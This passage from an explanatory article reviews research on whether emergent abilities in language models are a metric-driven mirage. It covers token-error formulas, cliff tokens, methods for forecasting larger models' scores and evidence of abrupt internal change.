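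Both groups varied the length of the task for a fixed model, whereas the "mirage" paper's charts hold length fixed and vary model size. A curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro at many lengths cannot show how exact match would rise from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 100-billion-parameter one, because that depends on how the error rate and any dependence between errors change with size. Unlike GPT-3, Raju and Netrapalli's models all reasoned at length before answering, so many of the steps that could go wrong were not tokens of the answer.

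### When a few tokens decide the outcome

In free text and long reasoning, tokens differ even more in how much they matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that these "key" tokens carry most of the risk. They split the formula in two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Of n tokens, k are key tokens with error rate e_key, and the rest have a much lower rate, e_non.

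Concentrating the errors in a few key tokens does not by itself make a perfect output more likely. If 100 tokens each have a 1% error rate, the chance of a perfect output is 37%. If nine key tokens share all of that risk, each has an error rate of 11% and the chance is 35%. The benefit depends on a further hypothesis, that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the output length, n. If k only doubles when the output is four times as long, the chance of a perfect output at 400 tokens is 12%, compared with 2% if every token has a 1% error rate.

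Arbuzov and colleagues have not fitted this model to data, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. They also use "correct" more loosely than exact match does, accepting a harmless synonym that exact match would score 0. Their argument matters for essays and long conversations, but much less for sums, where every digit must be right.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for decisive tokens directly. They had seven small open models, from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families, solve problems from three mathematics benchmarks. At each token of a solution, they sampled 64 continuations to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. They call a token a cliff token if it lowers this chance by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling noise. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a second 7 where it needed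 a 3 when factorizing 1,092, and most continuations from there were wrong.

In failed solutions to grade-school problems, the same model recovered 60% of the time when it restarted just before the first cliff token, but only 23% of the time when it kept that token. A single token can therefore greatly reduce the chance of success, but the model can often recover. Of the 358 solutions that contained a cliff token, 32.4% still reached the right answer. On one competition problem, Qwen3 4B produced two cliff tokens, and its chance of success fell as low as 16%. After it wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic, that chance rose back to 80%.

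Ko and colleagues' results show where p^L stops applying, although they do not test it. If a grader checks only the final answer, a solution can contain wrong tokens and still score 1, so L cannot be the length of the whole solution.

The share of cliff tokens that the model wrote with near certainty also rose with model size. In Qwen3 it went from 30% at 0.6 billion parameters to 48% at 8 billion, and Llama showed the same trend. Chance in sampling plays a smaller part in such errors, so larger models' failures may depend more on the question. Their results would then be closer to the case of mixed easy and hard questions, where p^L underestimates exact-match accuracy.

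### What the paper's critics objected to

The papers that test the formula most directly were not written in reply to the "mirage" paper. Raju and Netrapalli do not cite it, and Hou and colleagues do not discuss it in their main text. Arbuzov and colleagues were responding to Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who had used the same formula to argue that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail on long outputs.

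Critics of the "mirage" paper have mostly not questioned its assumption that token errors are independent. Berti and colleagues object to its metrics, its axes and its lack of statistical tests. Commenters in the LessWrong thread argue about whether the smoother metrics are natural and whether they would have predicted anything in advance. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) accepts multiplying the per-token accuracies, comparing it to k coins that must all come up heads.

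The ReFORM Reading Group slides state the condition "if tokens are independent" before giving the formula. They then suggest that many of the capabilities people care about may not be smooth functions of per-token probabilities, a doubt that would remain even if tokens were independent.

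## If the formula is only approximate, are the jumps still a mirage?

Calling a jump a mirage can mean that it depends on the metric, that researchers could have predicted it, or that nothing inside the model changed abruptly. The "mirage" paper gives good evidence that many jumps depend on the metric. That evidence mostly holds even though the independence assumption fails, because edit distance doesn't rely on that assumption. The other two claims need separate evidence, most of which came later from other experiments.

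### A wrong sum is still wrong

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei agrees that some jumps disappear under a softer metric but doesn't think this makes them less significant. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit, and any scheme for that would be arbitrary.

Wei also disputes that the metric explains every case. The p^L model assumes a smooth loss, but on a BIG-Bench task called IPA transliterate, the cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink. If p rises abruptly, exact match will too, even for a one-token answer. Wei points to other tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. Steady improvement in p can't produce that dip, because p^L always rises with p. These are a few chosen examples, so they show that exceptions exist but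 are weak evidence of how common such exceptions are.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist writing on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts the multiplication behind p^L but still concludes that not every emergent ability is a mirage. As an athlete trains, the height they can jump rises gradually, but their chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply. Reasoning is similar because it often takes many steps that all have to be right. The sharp rise in usefulness is real even if each step improves smoothly.

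Neither argument about usefulness contradicts the narrower claim that a different metric would smooth the curve. The best reason to care about partial credit on a sum is that it might give advance warning. According to the abstract of the "mirage" paper, metrics that give partial credit produce "smooth, continuous, predictable changes", and Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". But the paper did not use small models to forecast the score of a larger one.

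### Forecasting a larger model

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said in Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," Li said. Wei would consider a smooth substitute metric very significant if it could predict exact-match accuracy, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

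The formula does suggest a method. Taking logarithms twice turns exact match = exp(−L(N/c)^α) into a straight line:

log(−log(exact match)) = α log N + constant

Since α is negative, the line slopes down as exact match rises. A researcher could measure a few small models, draw the line and extend it, but a model with a measured score of zero can't be plotted.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, got around this by sampling answers to each question until one or two passed, up to a limit of about 100,000 tries. If the first correct answer comes on try 40,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 40,000. They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They then used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the performance of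 the largest one.

Their derivation multiplies conditional probabilities, so it doesn't require errors to be independent, but it does assume that the loss on every token falls at the same rate. They also fitted a separate curve to each question, which avoids the error from averaging p over easy and hard questions. For questions that the small models rarely or never passed, they estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer.

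| Task | Training data | Actual score | Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Code | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| Writing code | Mixed | 4.28% | 4.40% | 2.9% |
| Date questions | Mixed | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Guessing films from emoji | Mixed | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

These are good forecasts, and researchers often cite the emoji task as emergent. The error of 0.05% is probably partly luck, given the other three errors. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for fitting, and no score had passed 6%, so the forecasts stop well before the steep part of the curve.

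### Tasks that speed up

Hu and colleagues then found tasks that departed from the straight line in a direction that multi-step reasoning can't easily explain. Suppose a task has several steps, and step i succeeds with probability exp(−cᵢN^(−αᵢ)), where each αᵢ is now positive. Multiplying the probabilities gives

−log(success) = c₁N^(−α₁) + c₂N^(−α₂) + …

Steps with a large α improve quickly and soon contribute almost nothing to the sum, so the slowest-improving steps come to make up most of it. Hu and colleagues prove that log(−log(success)) is therefore convex in log N, meaning that it falls less and less steeply as models grow.

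For example, suppose two steps contribute 10/N and 1/N^0.25, where N is model size. For models of size 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the sum is 11, 1.56, 0.42 and 0.19, so it falls by a factor of about 7, then 3.8, then 2.2. If all the steps improve at the same rate, as in p^L, the sum falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in size. In neither case can the factor increase as models get larger.

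The researchers tested this on eight BIG-Bench "unnatural in-context learning" tasks, which require a model to pick up a deliberately odd pattern from a few examples. Growth sped up on five tasks. On the other three, the smallest models never passed within the limit, so there were too few points to judge. Multiplying the accuracies of the steps can still produce an apparent jump on an ordinary chart, but it can't produce this acceleration if each step follows a power law.

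Hu and colleagues propose instead that a model contains several "circuits", or internal pathways, that can solve the same task, and that it succeeds if the best one does. A circuit that is poor in small models but improves quickly eventually takes over, and growth then speeds up. A two-circuit curve fitted the results better than a straight line did. This is weak support, because the curve has more adjustable constants and Hu and colleagues call their validation "superficial". They also fitted the accelerating tasks but did not forecast them.

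Each task had just 20 questions, and averaging may be a simpler explanation. The theorem applies to a single question, whereas the published scores are averages over questions. Suppose half the questions are hard, with −log(success) 20 times as large as on the easy ones, and that −log(success) falls tenfold on every question from one model to the next. If it starts at 1 on the easy questions, three successive models have average scores of 18%, 52% and 90%. The −log of the average score then falls 2.6-fold from the first model to the second and 6.5-fold from the second to the third, so growth appears to speed up even though it is steady on every question. Hu and colleagues fitted one curve per task here because they expected the questions to be similar in difficulty. The averaging effect is largest once scores are well above zero, so it may not explain results from such small models.

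Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, favor the multi-step explanation. Their questions involve Korean holidays, lunar dates, ages and forms of address, and take five to seven steps to solve. Models trained with fewer than 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that. GPT-4o judged the answers and identified the step where each wrong one failed. The researchers then fitted straight lines to the weaker models' accuracy at each step. The lines predicted the five best models' accuracy well at every step except the last.

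In one of the two question sets, the last step is a simple division, which few people would call an emergent ability. Son and colleagues therefore suggest that the jump comes from errors accumulated over the earlier steps. This explanation fits the results only loosely, since accumulating errors should make the straight line fit gradually worse at each step instead of failing only at the end. Each set had only 50 questions, and the models came from different companies with different training methods. The best model, OpenAI's o1, reasons at length before answering, so the models differed in more than training compute.

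### Smooth scores can still be hard to predict

A year after the "mirage" paper, its three authors and other colleagues tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). For each question, they measured how closely the score tracked the computing power used in training.

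On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the log-probability of the correct option correlated above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. Comparing the correct option with the wrong ones, as any multiple-choice score must, lowered that share to about 40%. The Brier score, which the "mirage" paper had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, did not restore the lost predictability, and accuracy was even less predictable.

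The cause is the probability that a model assigns to the wrong options. If the correct option out of four gets 40%, the model answers correctly when the other three get 20% each, but incorrectly when one of them gets 50%. Forecasting the score therefore means forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, and these probabilities vary by orders of magnitude. This result doesn't affect p^L, but it weakens the earlier suggestion that a continuous metric makes progress predictable.

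In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make emergence easier to forecast. By November, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had proposed a promising method in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They kept the original pass-or-fail score but made the questions easier by showing models part of a worked solution, so that small models that score zero unaided get some answers right. They then fitted the scores with a single S-shaped function of β₁C + β₂H + β₃, where C is the logarithm of a model's size or training compute, H is the amount of help, and the βs are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without help.

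Across five model families and three benchmarks, the hinted forecast had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a curve fitted only to unaided scores. In the most extreme case, the unaided curve was fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models and predicted nearly 100% on a mathematics competition for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points. The pass-or-fail score still jumps, but the jump can be roughly forecast from small models.

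The method needs a worked solution to every question, and only one of the five families was a series built to study scaling. The larger models already existed, so the predictions were not forecasts of unseen systems. The same researchers found a smooth metric much less helpful for a related task, ranking seven models that all scored close to zero. Ranking the models by their loss on the correct solutions agreed with the true ranking no better than chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, and did somewhat better on the mathematics competition.

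### What changes inside the model

Re-scoring fixed outputs can't show whether anything changed abruptly inside the models that produced them. In Quanta Magazine, Anthropic researcher Alex Tamkin praised the "mirage" paper's treatment of multistep tasks but added, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." Tamkin said the literature still shows jumps even for one-step predictions and continuous metrics.

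Du and colleagues report such a case. They trained more than 30 models and plotted their benchmark scores against the loss on training text instead of model size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Two of these four, MMLU and C-Eval, are collections of multiple-choice exam questions, and the threshold remained when the researchers scored the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. That measure doesn't involve a long answer, so p^L can't explain the threshold. The other two contain mathematics word problems, and the researchers report only exact match for them, so the metric could still be responsible. On all four benchmarks, scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping.

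Zhao, Qin and colleagues offer a different account in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Most scaling charts show one training run at each model size. Zhao's team trained small transformers on addition 200 times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

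To check whether exact match had caused the split, the researchers replaced it with the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged over questions. This is a natural smooth counterpart to exact match, and it doesn't multiply across the tokens of the answer. The runs still fell into two groups.

The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with model size, while the most common result jumped. A chart with one run per size can therefore show a sudden leap if one model fails and the next larger one succeeds. The split between successful and unsuccessful runs did appear abruptly. When the researchers varied depth, no run succeeded with fewer than three layers, and some succeeded at three. So the ability has a minimum model size, but that can be well below the size at which the most common result jumps.

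Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, one group of runs scored near zero and the other at least 25%, and the runs' losses on MMLU also formed groups. Guessing would score 25%, so the split mainly reflects whether a run learned to answer in the right format. Learning the format is a real change, though less impressive than suddenly acquiring knowledge, and it may also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found.

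Variation between runs also affects how accurate the forecasts are. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a version of the hinted method in which a stronger model helped to choose each token. Their mean error was 3.3 points when they averaged over several runs for most model sizes, and 10.2 points when they used only one run per size.

Other evidence of abrupt change comes from following a single model through training, which is a different question from comparing models of different sizes. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time. The average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters over a short stretch of training, while its loss fell smoothly. They interpret this as a phase transition and describe their measures as free of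 arbitrary cutoffs. But they count a word as correct only if the whole word appears in the training text, which is a form of exact match, so smooth progress on single letters could produce the same jump.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) offers more persuasive evidence from a study of copying. Howe measured how much better models predict a random sequence the second time it appears. In Pythia, a family of open models, this advantage jumped from 0.02 to 9.7 units of loss between two neighboring saved versions, even though the metric is continuous. An internal component that attends to the previous token had started to form before the jump. In 30 small models that Howe trained, monitoring this component gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of training, while a rule based on training loss gave only 50 steps.

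Howe's warning sign has to be specific to the ability. In an artificial language where the same component was useful for other reasons, the sign gave a false alarm for all ten models that could not learn to copy. Adding a second signal, early signs of copying in the model's predictions, removed the false alarms. For most reported emergent abilities, nobody has identified a component to watch. Berti and colleagues argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and that researchers should look for an internal mechanism that explains the ability. By their account, most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way.
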